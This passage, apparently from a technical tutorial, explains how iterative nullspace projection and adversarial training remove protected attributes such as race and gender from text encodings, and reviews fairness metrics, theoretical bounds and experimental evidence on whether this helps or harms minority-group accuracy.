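# Removing protected attributes from text encodings with nullspace projection and adversarial training, and the effect on minority-group accuracy

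## Text encodings, protected attributes and the measurement of group accuracy

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as positive or negative sentiment for a tweet or a profession for a biography. Most modern classifiers first turn the text into a list of numbers, called an encoding or representation, and then compute the answer from those numbers alone. Encodings usually contain more information than the classification requires. A second classifier can often predict the race, gender or age of a tweet's author from its encoding, even though nobody trained the first classifier to detect these attributes. A group membership like these, on which the decision should not depend, is called a protected attribute.

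Of the several methods for removing protected attributes from text encodings, adversarial training and iterative nullspace projection (INLP) account for much of the literature. In adversarial training, the network that produces the encodings trains alongside a second network, the adversary, which is trained to predict the attribute. The first network incurs a penalty whenever the adversary predicts correctly. INLP works on existing encodings. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction in the encodings that the classifier relied on, and repeats.

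Nullspace projection and adversarial training can each make the attribute harder to recover from the encoding, reduce the difference in error rates between groups, or make the classifier more accurate for the group on which it had been least accurate. A method can achieve the first effect without the second, or the second without the third, so it matters which of them an experiment measured.

### The encoder and the final layer

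Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, the paper that introduced INLP, write a classifier $f$ applied to a text $x$ as

$$f(x) = W \cdot enc(x)$$

Here $enc$, the encoder, is the whole network except its last layer, and $W$ is that last layer, a table of weights with one row per class. The encoder produces a vector, often several hundred numbers long. For each class, the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the class with the highest total. All the information the last layer uses about the text comes from this vector, so the encoding is an attractive place to intervene. If nothing in the vector predicts the author's race, the decision cannot depend on race, whatever the weights in $W$.

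To test whether encodings reveal a protected attribute, researchers freeze the encoder, collect its encodings, and train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from them. The attacker's accuracy on unseen texts is the leakage. Leakage is meaningful only relative to the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% for two groups of equal size, or the share of the largest group when sizes differ.

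In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder on tweets to predict only sentiment, using data where race and sentiment were uncorrelated. An attacker still recovered race from the encodings 64.5% of the time, against a chance rate of 50%. A network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9%, so the sentiment encoder had lost much of the information about race but still kept a good part of it. This is probably partly because ordinary training doesn't reward an encoder for discarding that information. People express the same feeling in different dialects, and the encodings from an encoder that handles several dialects will tend to reflect which one a text uses.

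The simpler remedy of leaving the attribute out of the input fails when other features predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this remedy "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. Text contains many such features. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from online biographies, then tried to predict gender from the remaining text. They sampled equal numbers of men and women within each occupation so that a classifier could not infer gender from the job. A model that only recorded which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network 68.2%. The predictions relied heavily on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to remove every word that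 correlates with gender because there are so many.

Recent language models pick up fainter cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés for jobs in Singapore without names, adding only spoken languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested inferred ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.) The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from spoken languages. Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score fell from 0.972 with every marker present to 0.130 once the languages were removed along with the other markers. Tan and colleagues chose recognisable markers and asked the models directly instead of probing encodings, so these scores show what a text can reveal more than what a typical encoding retains.

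The amount of protected information that can be recovered from text encodings varies widely. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fed hospital notes to the language model Llama-3.1-8B without the race field from the patient's record, and tried to recover that field, in five equally frequent categories, from the model's internal vectors. Accuracy was about 32% using the average of the vectors for all the words in the prompt and only about 23% using the vector of the last word alone, against a chance rate of 20%. The hospital recorded these categories, which may differ from how patients would describe themselves. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that linear classifiers trained on every layer of Gemma and Llama models did poorly at predicting users' demographics from their conversations. Leakage is common, but its size depends on the data, the attribute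 and the exact vector, so anyone planning to remove an attribute should first measure how much of it is there.

### The two main datasets

Most of the evidence on INLP and adversarial removal in text classification comes from two datasets. Both contain many texts, each with a target label and a group label. Nobody asked the people described by the group labels which group they belonged to.

The first dataset consists of tweets. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) aimed to identify African-American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. The researchers took public tweets from 2013 with US coordinates and matched each to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the local population shares of four categories, which were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic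 Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then fitted a statistical model that has one word distribution per category and treats each tweet as a mixture of the four. The model bases its initial estimate of the mixture on the user's neighbourhood and adjusts it according to the tweet's words, so a tweet from a heavily Black area can still get a low AAE score if its vocabulary is more typical of another category. The resulting dataset covers 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

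Elazar and Goldberg turned this corpus into a test for attribute removal. They kept tweets whose label had a confidence above 80%, and used AAE and Standard American English (SAE) as stand-ins for Black and white authors. To label sentiment, they made lists of positive and negative emojis and dropped tweets that mixed the two. They then deleted the emojis from the remaining tweets and trained the classifier to predict which kind each tweet had contained.

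The dialect and emoji labels are both rough. Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African-Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are African-American, and they regard the census figures as a rough proxy for the author and the neighbourhood. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains that a tweet can score high for AAE because of where its author lives or because of the words in it. Since the words helped to produce the label, the text is bound to predict it well, and Elazar and Goldberg describe the data as an extreme case. The encodings here leak dialect and neighbourhood. A gain in accuracy for the AAE group is good evidence about people who write in that dialect but weak evidence about Black authors who do not. The emoji labels are also noisy, and one tweet counted as a classifier error reads "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy".

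The advantage of the Twitter dataset is that researchers can control its composition. Ravfogel and colleagues kept the totals for each race and each sentiment equal and varied only the skew, which is how strongly race and sentiment were associated. At a ratio of 0.5, each sentiment class is half AAE and half SAE. At 0.8, AAE tweets make up 80% of the happy class and 20% of the sad one, so a classifier can improve its accuracy by using dialect to predict sentiment.

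The second collection, Bias in Bios, comes from the paper of the same name. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that opened with a name followed by "is a" and an occupational title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies. They took the profession label from the opening sentence. The classifier is given only the rest of the biography, so it has to predict "nurse", for instance, from a degree and some years of experience in patient support. English biographies usually use the third person, so they took a binary gender label from the pronouns "he" and "she", and they describe this gender as likely self-identified.

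The dataset's gender labels are only likely to be correct, because the subjects may not have written their own biographies. The labels also leave out people who are neither men nor women, and people with biographies online differ from the workforce at large. The limited evidence on labelling errors is reassuring. *MultiContrievers* (2024) checked 20 random biographies by hand and agreed with the dataset's labels every time, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate as high as about 14%. At least one class seems less reliable: *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) found the annotations for the profession "model" inconsistent and dropped it.

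Small groups also make accuracy hard to measure. Men make up 55% of the biographies and women 45%, but the professions differ much more in size, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. Splitting a small profession by gender and then setting aside a quarter of the data for testing can leave very few people in a group, and a rate computed on them will vary a lot by chance.

### Measures of performance by group

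All the usual measures need the same three facts about each text: the true class $Y$, the predicted class $\hat{Y}$ and the group $Z$. The basic one is the true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall. It is the share of a group's members of a given class whom the classifier assigns to that class:

$$TPR_{z,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = z,\ Y = y)$$

The TPR gap for a class is the difference between two groups $z$ and $z'$:

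$$Gap_{z,y} = TPR_{z,y} - TPR_{z',y}$$

One classifier built by De-Arteaga and colleagues correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

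With 28 professions there are 28 gaps, and a plain average would let positive and negative ones cancel. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore use the root mean square, or RMS gap, over the set of classes $C$:

$$Gap^{RMS}_{z} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y \in C} (Gap_{z,y})^2}$$

Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, but it also removes the sign, so an RMS gap doesn't show which group did worse. The RMS gap also weights every class equally, so rappers count as much as professors, even though the dataset has 84 times as many professors.

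Worst-group accuracy takes a different approach and ignores gaps altogether. One computes the accuracy for each group $g$ and reports the lowest, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) sets out:

$$\min_{g}\ P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid G = g)$$

Studies report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group a classifier handles worst, because neural networks can be highly accurate on average yet consistently fail on atypical groups (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). Some studies use the F1 score instead of accuracy. Studies also define groups differently. Some group everyone with the same protected attribute, while others group people who share both the attribute and the true class, which makes worst-group accuracy the lowest true positive rate (TPR) in the data. Two papers can therefore report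 different quantities as the "worst-group accuracy" of the same classifier.

Three further terms describe conditions that a classifier either meets or fails. They are easiest to state for a yes-or-no decision, with 1 for the favourable answer. Demographic parity requires that each group receive it equally often:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 1)$$

Equal opportunity requires this only among people who truly belong to the favourable class, which amounts to a TPR gap of zero:

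$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 0,\ Y = 1) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 1,\ Y = 1)$$

Equalised odds asks for the same equality among people who do not belong to it, so that false positive rates match as well:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 0,\ Y = y) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 1,\ Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, had two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a firm can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. The second is that it can rule out a perfect classifier. Suppose that 30% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% of the men are. A classifier that made no mistakes would reproduce these base rates, so it would violate parity by 20 points while satisfying equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly. The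 second objection matters for attribute removal because an encoding with no trace of gender forces the predictions towards parity.

Equal opportunity and equalised odds share a weakness, noted by Hardt and colleagues, in that a classifier satisfies both if it gives everybody the same answer. Such a classifier also satisfies demographic parity. A program that labelled every biography in Bias in Bios "professor" would have an RMS gap of zero and an accuracy of about 30%.

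### Levelling down

Few people would deploy that program, but milder versions are easy to miss. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members who truly belong to the class. A classifier starts with a TPR of 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B, and someone tries two methods of removing the protected attribute.

| | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | TPR gap | Lowest TPR | Correctly identified, of 2,000 |
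|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1,400 |
| Method 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1,350 |
| Method 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1,130 |

Method 2 has the smallest gap, but it does worse than the original classifier for both groups, missing 50 more people in group B and 220 more in group A. Method 1 has a slightly larger gap than method 2. Compared with the original classifier, it finds 50 more people in group B but misses 100 more in group A. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed case does, and on whether another method could have achieved the same gain in group B with fewer extra misses in group A.

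Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that much of the field does this by default. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. A hospital can first move the Black patients about whom the system is least certain from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes like this reduce accuracy too much, and a gap may still remain. The hospital could then equalize recall by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this detects no additional cancers and leaves some white patients undiagnosed.

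Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute this to how people select models. A condition such as equal opportunity requires two rates to match but does not set their level. Developers then pick the most accurate model that meets the condition. Accuracy falls least when the decisions changed are those about which the classifier is least certain. Every group has such cases, so the most accurate way to make the rates equal is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. They also cite work on computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering average recall for every group. Readers of such studies often cannot tell, because the studies usually report only the difference between the groups' rates.

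A method that treats groups differently will at least raise the rate of the worse-off group. Removing a protected attribute from a text encoding tries to stop the classifier from inferring who belongs to which group. If it succeeds, that improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the gap between groups may shrink because performance gets better or worse for everyone.

The critique applies only to losses that don't benefit the other group, and it is strongest where correct classification is good in itself, as in a diagnosis. If a firm has ten interviews to give, one group's loss may well be another's gain, and a fall in the higher TPR is then harder to condemn. In either case, it is sensible to do what Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, which is to set a minimum rate that every group must reach and choose among the models that meet it. With a minimum of 0.65 in the example above, method 1 passes,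 while method 2 and the original classifier fail. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, suggest a similar but weaker test, in which the gap should fall substantially and the group that did worse at the start should end up no worse than before.

### Which group should benefit

Applying either test requires knowing which group one is trying to help. In this literature, "minority" or "disadvantaged" group can mean at least three things: the group with the fewest examples in the data, the group that anti-discrimination law is meant to protect or that has historically needed such protection, or the group for which the classifier performs worst. Zhu and colleagues use the third meaning, defining the "protected group" as the one with the lower performance before any intervention.

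The first meaning does not apply to the Twitter dataset as a whole, because the researchers made the two groups equally large. But at a skew of 0.8, AAE tweets are scarce among the sad tweets and SAE tweets are scarce among the happy ones. A method that helps whichever group is rare in a class would therefore help AAE tweets in the sad class and SAE tweets in the happy class.

The pattern is similar in Bias in Bios. Within a profession, the less common gender tends to have the lower true positive rate (TPR). De-Arteaga and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 between the share of women in an occupation and the TPR gap in women's favour. The classifier often fails to identify female surgeons and male interior designers, who are both rare in their professions. Across the whole dataset, women are the slightly smaller group and the one whose treatment in hiring prompted the research,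 but they do not have the lower TPR. In Zhu and colleagues' baseline without debiasing, overall TPR was 80.58% for women and 78.70% for men. Men are therefore the protected group across all professions under Zhu and colleagues' own definition.

Differences within individual professions were much larger than that two-point lead and went in both directions, and the same classifier had an RMS gap of 15.65 points. It recognised 36% of female surgeons and 62% of male ones, and it also recognised women less often than men among DJs, comedians and rappers. Among interior designers, it recognised 69% of the women and 44% of the men. A group's overall rate also depends on which professions its members hold, since some are easier to recognise than others. Women can therefore have the higher overall rate even though a female surgeon is much less likely than a male one to show up in the search.

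## When removing the attribute can raise a group's accuracy and when it cannot

A classifier may do poorly on a group because it uses the protected attribute as a shortcut, the groups' base rates differ, the group expresses the target differently, or the group's training examples are too few or badly labelled. Removing the attribute directly targets only the shortcut. It may leave the other problems unchanged or make them worse, and real datasets often have several of these problems at once.

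### Causes of low accuracy

A classifier takes a shortcut when it predicts the target from the attribute and neglects better evidence in the text. The Twitter dataset at a skew of 0.8 invites this. Suppose, for simplicity, that each tweet contains a single clue to its sentiment, which points the right way 75% of the time in both dialects. Since 80% of AAE tweets are happy, an AAE tweet with a sad clue is still more likely to be happy than sad (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, against 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15). The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the clue and calls every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad. Deleting dialect while keeping the clue has these effects on AAE tweets, and SAE tweets are the mirror image:

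| | Happy AAE tweets | Sad AAE tweets | All AAE, test data with the same skew | All AAE, test data without skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses dialect | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Classifier uses only the clue | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Removal improves accuracy on the sad AAE tweets in either case, but whether it raises accuracy for the AAE group as a whole depends on the test data.

Differences in base rates can look the same as this in the training data. In the earlier example, where 30% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, gender helps predict the occupation when a biography is vague, so a classifier that uses it will be right more often but will miss more male nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues created the skew in the tweet data, whereas the association between gender and nursing will probably still be there when someone uses the classifier. Jones and Glocker (2025), in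 *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, argue that nobody can tell from the data alone which associations a classifier may use, because conflicting causal explanations can fit the same data. Someone who knows the field has to decide which associations to allow.

When a word signals different feelings in AAE and SAE, a model can use the dialect to interpret it. If removal deletes the dialect information before the encoder has used it to represent the word's meaning, the classifier has to interpret the word the same way for both groups, and that interpretation is likely to be wrong for the smaller group.

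Removal also adds no examples and corrects no labels. It might still help a badly labelled group indirectly, by making the groups share a rule. The best prediction from a text $x$ is a blend of group-specific rules, weighted by how likely the text is to come from each group $z$:

$$P(Y = y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(Y = y \mid x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z \mid x)$$

If the text reveals the group, one weight is close to 1 and each group in effect gets its own rule. If it doesn't, every group gets the same weighted average of the rules. Sharing a rule helps a group whose own rule was learned from bad labels, but hurts a group that needs a different rule.

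Jones and Glocker tested this with medical images. For each of eleven combinations of a dataset and an attribute, they labelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and compared the resulting models with models trained on the original labels. They measured how easily a classifier could identify the group using AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The mislabelled group lost more accuracy as groups became easier to identify, but the loss was not statistically significant where the AUROC was below 0.9. In those cases, the mislabelled group seems to have benefited from the other group's correct labels.

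Removing the attribute did little to protect a badly labelled group in a direct test by Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They altered one group's training data by dropping half of its sick patients, labelling half of them as healthy, or blurring the images of half of them. They then tested on unaltered data. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial removal raised the altered group's accuracy only when the images were blurred and the group was easy to identify. When the groups were hard to identify, it substantially lowered accuracy for both.

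The success with blurring is weak evidence for removing dialect information. The blur was present only in training, so the model had to unlearn a difference that was absent at test time. Dialect differences will remain, because AAE speakers will go on writing in AAE.

### Test data that resemble the training data

Jones and colleagues also prove a general limit. They divide the input into features that the target causes, such as a lesion in a scan, and features that the attribute causes, such as skin colour. If the attribute's features add nothing to the prediction once the target's features are known, a well-trained encoder will leave them out and there is nothing to remove. If they do add something in training, they add the same in test data from the same source, so removing them loses information about the target. Removing information that ordinary training would have kept can therefore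 be harmless only if the test data differ from the training data. In experiments with random splits of unaltered data, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups in all eleven combinations.

This proof concerns the information available about the target over the whole test set, so it doesn't rule out a gain for one part of that set, such as the sad AAE tweets above. It also assumes that an encoder keeps only information that helps predict the target, which may not hold for encoders like Elazar and Goldberg's that retain race when it is uncorrelated with sentiment. If the retained information doesn't help predict the target, removing it may not lower accuracy, but it won't raise accuracy much either if the final layer was already ignoring it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that removal could help a model with too little training data by narrowing what it can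 learn, though they doubt this applies to large models trained on large datasets.

### Marginal and class-conditional independence

In the tweet example, the encoding that keeps only the clue still leaks dialect. Happy clues appear in 65% of AAE tweets (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) and 35% of SAE tweets, so an attacker who guesses AAE whenever the clue is happy is right 65% of the time. Among tweets with the same true sentiment, however, the clue carries no information about dialect, so whether the attribute has been removed depends on whether one compares all tweets or only those with the same sentiment.

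Write $H = enc(X)$ for the encoding. Marginal independence means that the encoding has the same distribution in every group. For every set $S$ of possible encodings,

$$P(H \in S \mid Z = 0) = P(H \in S \mid Z = 1)$$

Class-conditional independence means that it has the same distribution in every group among people of the same true class:

$$P(H \in S \mid Z = 0,\ Y = y) = P(H \in S \mid Z = 1,\ Y = y) \quad \text{for every class } y$$

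Marginal independence implies demographic parity. The final layer receives only the encoding, so it gives the favourable answer exactly when $H$ falls in some fixed set $S_1$. Then

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 0) = P(H \in S_1 \mid Z = 0) = P(H \in S_1 \mid Z = 1) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 1)$$

The same argument, applied separately to the people of each true class, shows that class-conditional independence implies equalised odds:

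$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 0, Y = y) = P(H \in S_1 \mid Z = 0, Y = y) = P(H \in S_1 \mid Z = 1, Y = y) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = 1, Y = y)$$

Both proofs fail if the final layer also receives the group or applies a different threshold to each group. With many classes, such as the professions in Bias in Bios, class-conditional independence makes the TPR gap zero in every class, so the RMS gap is also zero. Neither form of independence, nor the fairness condition it implies, determines how accurate the classifier is for any group.

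For a yes-or-no target, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds together when base rates differ. Let $\pi_z$ be the base rate in group $z$. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and false positive rate (FPR), and the share of group $z$ that receives the favourable answer is

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = z) = FPR + \pi_z\,(TPR - FPR)$$

If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ differ, these shares can be equal only when TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier accepts people in the class at the same rate as people outside it. Class-conditional independence is therefore the better criterion for preserving real differences in base rates, and INLP has a class-by-class variant designed for this.

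Equalised odds still permits the groups to have different overall accuracy. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, show that the difference in their error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ is

$$|e_0 - e_1| = |\pi_0 - \pi_1| \cdot |FPR - FNR|$$

where FNR is the false negative rate, or $1 - TPR$. With base rates of 0.8 and 0.2, an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3, one group has 26% errors and the other 14%. The difference disappears if the two kinds of error are equally common, as they are in the clue-only encoding.

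Class-conditional independence can also erase useful differences within a class. If texts labeled "negative" mostly express mild displeasure in one group and fury in the other, the condition still requires the two groups' encodings to match within that class. The classifier may predict the label almost as well, but the encoding no longer shows how angry a writer was.

### A lower bound on the two groups' errors

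Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under marginal independence, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, whatever method is used.

The proof takes two steps. Let $q_z = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = z)$ be the share of group $z$ that the classifier puts in the favourable class. If 80% of a group belong there and the classifier puts only 50% there, it must have got at least 30% of the group wrong. In general, $\pi_z - q_z$ is the share of the group that the classifier wrongly rejects minus the share it wrongly accepts, and the size of that difference cannot exceed the two shares added together:

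$$|\pi_z - q_z| \le e_z$$

Demographic parity makes $q_0$ and $q_1$ the same number, $q$. The distance between the two base rates is at most the distance from one of them to $q$ plus the distance from $q$ to the other:

$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \le |\pi_0 - q| + |q - \pi_1| \le e_0 + e_1$$

At a skew of 0.8, the base rates of happy tweets are 0.8 for AAE and 0.2 for SAE, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.6. The groups are the same size, so the average error is at least 0.3 and accuracy cannot exceed 70%. This limit applies to any classifier built on an encoding that is marginally independent of dialect. The clue-only encoding can reach 75% on the same data because it still carries information about dialect. Some of the accuracy lost to removal on skewed test data may therefore result from the base rates, in which case a better removal method would not recover it.

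The bound doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. A classifier that calls half of each group's tweets happy could divide them evenly, with at least 30% wrong in each group. One that calls 80% of each group's tweets happy could label every AAE tweet correctly and mislabel 60% of the SAE tweets. When the groups differ in size, high overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in the smaller one. If 90% of the tweets came from AAE authors, the second classifier could reach 94% accuracy overall while labeling only 40% of the SAE tweets correctly.

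The ceiling of 70% also needs full marginal independence. If the classifier favours one group somewhat more than the other, the bound loosens by exactly that difference:

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1| - |q_0 - q_1|$$

With prediction rates 20 points apart, for example, the ceiling in the Twitter case rises from 70% to 80%. If the base rates are equal, as at a skew of 0.5, the bound is zero and marginal independence need not reduce accuracy. A low bound does not guarantee low error, since a classifier can perform badly for many other reasons.

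### Experiments with the two kinds of independence

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compare the two conditions most directly in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, though they use five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray diagnosis tasks rather than text. One of the datasets is Adult, where the task is to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. To create large differences in base rates, they removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, which left base rates on Adult of about 6% for women and 31% for men. They then aligned the groups' encodings with fair normalizing flows, which learn to map the groups onto matching distributions, and trained several new attackers to check what group information remained.

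These are their main results for Adult, averaged over three training runs. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| | AUROC on income | AUROC of the best attacker on sex | Demographic parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Marginal independence | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Class-conditional independence | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

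Marginal independence nearly closed the gap in how often the model predicted a high income, as the theory requires. It also made the model much worse at predicting income and widened the gap in error rates. The effect was larger on Dutch census data, where AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the equalised-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. On the same data, the class-conditional form gave an AUROC of 0.89 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.03.

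Marginal independence widened the equalised-odds gap on four of the seven tasks but narrowed it on both X-ray tasks and on the COMPAS data on reoffending, where it fell from 0.15 to 0.11. The class-conditional form narrowed the gap on every task except the one on crime in US communities, whose dataset has only 1,994 rows.

The Adult figures deserve some caution, partly because they depend on the threshold at which the model predicts a high income. Parikh and colleagues chose this threshold to balance true and false positives. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the marginal method's equalised-odds gap on Adult was only 0.06, against 0.39 for ordinary training. That is hardly a success, because the model predicted a high income for very few people at that threshold, and its 78% accuracy was about the same as predicting a low income for everybody. On the Dutch data, the marginal method had the larger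 gap at both thresholds. The paper also reports inconsistent results for the class-conditional method on Adult. A table of individual runs lists equalised-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, far above the 0.08 in the main results. The individual runs also show more leakage within each income class, so they may come from a different configuration. Both tables show the harm from marginal independence on Adult, but only the main results show a benefit from the class-conditional form.

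### The case for similar encodings

Other results are more favourable to removal. Zhao and Gordon show that similar encodings can limit the difference between two groups' error rates:

$$|e_0 - e_1| \le n_0 + n_1 + d(H_0, H_1) + \min\big(D_0,\ D_1\big)$$

The noise $n_z$ is the error rate of the best rule for group $z$. The distance $d(H_0, H_1)$ is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of encodings, and marginal independence makes it zero. $D_z$ is how often the two groups' best rules disagree on members of group $z$. If noise is low and the same rule suits both groups, making the groups' encodings alike forces their error rates to be alike.

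Those conditions are demanding. If there were no noise, one rule fitted both groups and the encodings had the same distribution in each, the groups would need to have the same base rates. The guarantee is therefore strongest where the lower bound on errors has little or no effect. Removal can also delete evidence about the target, which increases the noise terms and offsets some of the benefit of shrinking the distance between the groups' encoding distributions. The result limits only the difference in error rates, so it can hold even if the gap narrows because the better-served group's accuracy falls.

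When Zhao and Gordon applied adversarial training to the Adult dataset, with its original base rates of 31% for men and 11% for women, the strongest setting made predictions less accurate for both groups. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.028. The difference between the two groups' error rates barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.112, but their sum rose from 0.275 to 0.360. These figures imply that the error rate rose from about 19.5% to 23.6% for men and from 8.0% to 12.4% for women. A milder setting reduced the parity gap almost as much, to 0.032, but raised the sum only to 0.295.

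Moderate removal also worked well in Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments. For one diagnosis, fluid in the lungs, a medium-strength marginal method reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.102 to 0.019, while AUROC fell only from 0.839 to 0.835. At nearly full strength, the gap was 0.048. They suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits from removal because their methods did not remove everything. They think ordinary training often encodes group membership more strongly than the task needs, and that removing the excess can help. They advise against full marginal independence unless base rates are nearly equal.

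How much accuracy is lost also depends on what other evidence the input contains. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), which tested a removal method on financial and criminal justice data, concludes that parity need not reduce accuracy much when factors uncorrelated with the attribute can predict the target. When a model predicts occupation from a biography, for example, gender adds little if the text lists a nursing degree and ten years on a ward, but it can add a lot if the text mentions only "a passion for helping people".

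Zhao and colleagues aimed directly for equal error rates by training one adversary for each true class and weighting the classes equally when training the classifier. On Adult, this nearly eliminated the difference in error rates between groups, which stayed around 0.12 with the other methods, but it raised the total error considerably. On COMPAS, where the two outcomes are about equally common, their method lost less accuracy than the other removal methods tested. How much accuracy is lost through removal seems to depend on the balance between target classes as well as the balance between groups.

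### New populations and new tasks

Even if removal succeeds on one dataset, it may not hold on another. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no encoding can guarantee demographic parity in every population unless it represents everyone identically. If a classifier accepts some members of one group and rejects some members of the other, it will violate parity completely on a population made up only of those people. Real shifts in population are milder, but the applicants for one job can easily differ from those for the next.

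Class-conditional independence holds up better than marginal independence when base rates change. If people of each class and group still write as before, the encodings still match within each class, but marginal independence fails because the mix of classes in each group has changed. Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by aligning encodings on data with equal base rates and testing on data with very unequal ones. The marginal method's demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the class-conditional method's equalised-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

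The weakness of the class-conditional form is that it depends on the target. Suppose a company cleans its encodings of biographies so that every classifier built on them satisfies equalised odds for recognising surgeons, then reuses them to recognise managers. Lechner and colleagues prove that no encoding can give this guarantee for two different tasks and also allow perfect accuracy on both, unless the groups have equal base rates in each. Because the guarantee covers every classifier built on the encodings, a perfect surgeon classifier would also have to satisfy equalised odds for managers, and a perfect manager classifier would have to satisfy them for surgeons, which is possible only if the base rates match.

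They also show that deleting the same feature can help or harm depending on what else the encoding contains. In their twelve-person example, one feature by itself carries no information about either group or class. They measure unfairness as the average of the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates. Deleting the feature from one set of features reduced the unfairness of the most accurate classifier from 1/3 to 0, but deleting it from another set raised unfairness from 0 to 1/6. Knowing how strongly a feature or direction is associated with the attribute is therefore not enough to predict how removing it will change each group's errors.

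## Running iterative nullspace projection

Researchers first tried to remove gender from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that each represent a single word. They did this by deleting one direction from the vectors, but much of the gender information remained, so INLP was developed to remove more of it.

### From one gender direction to many

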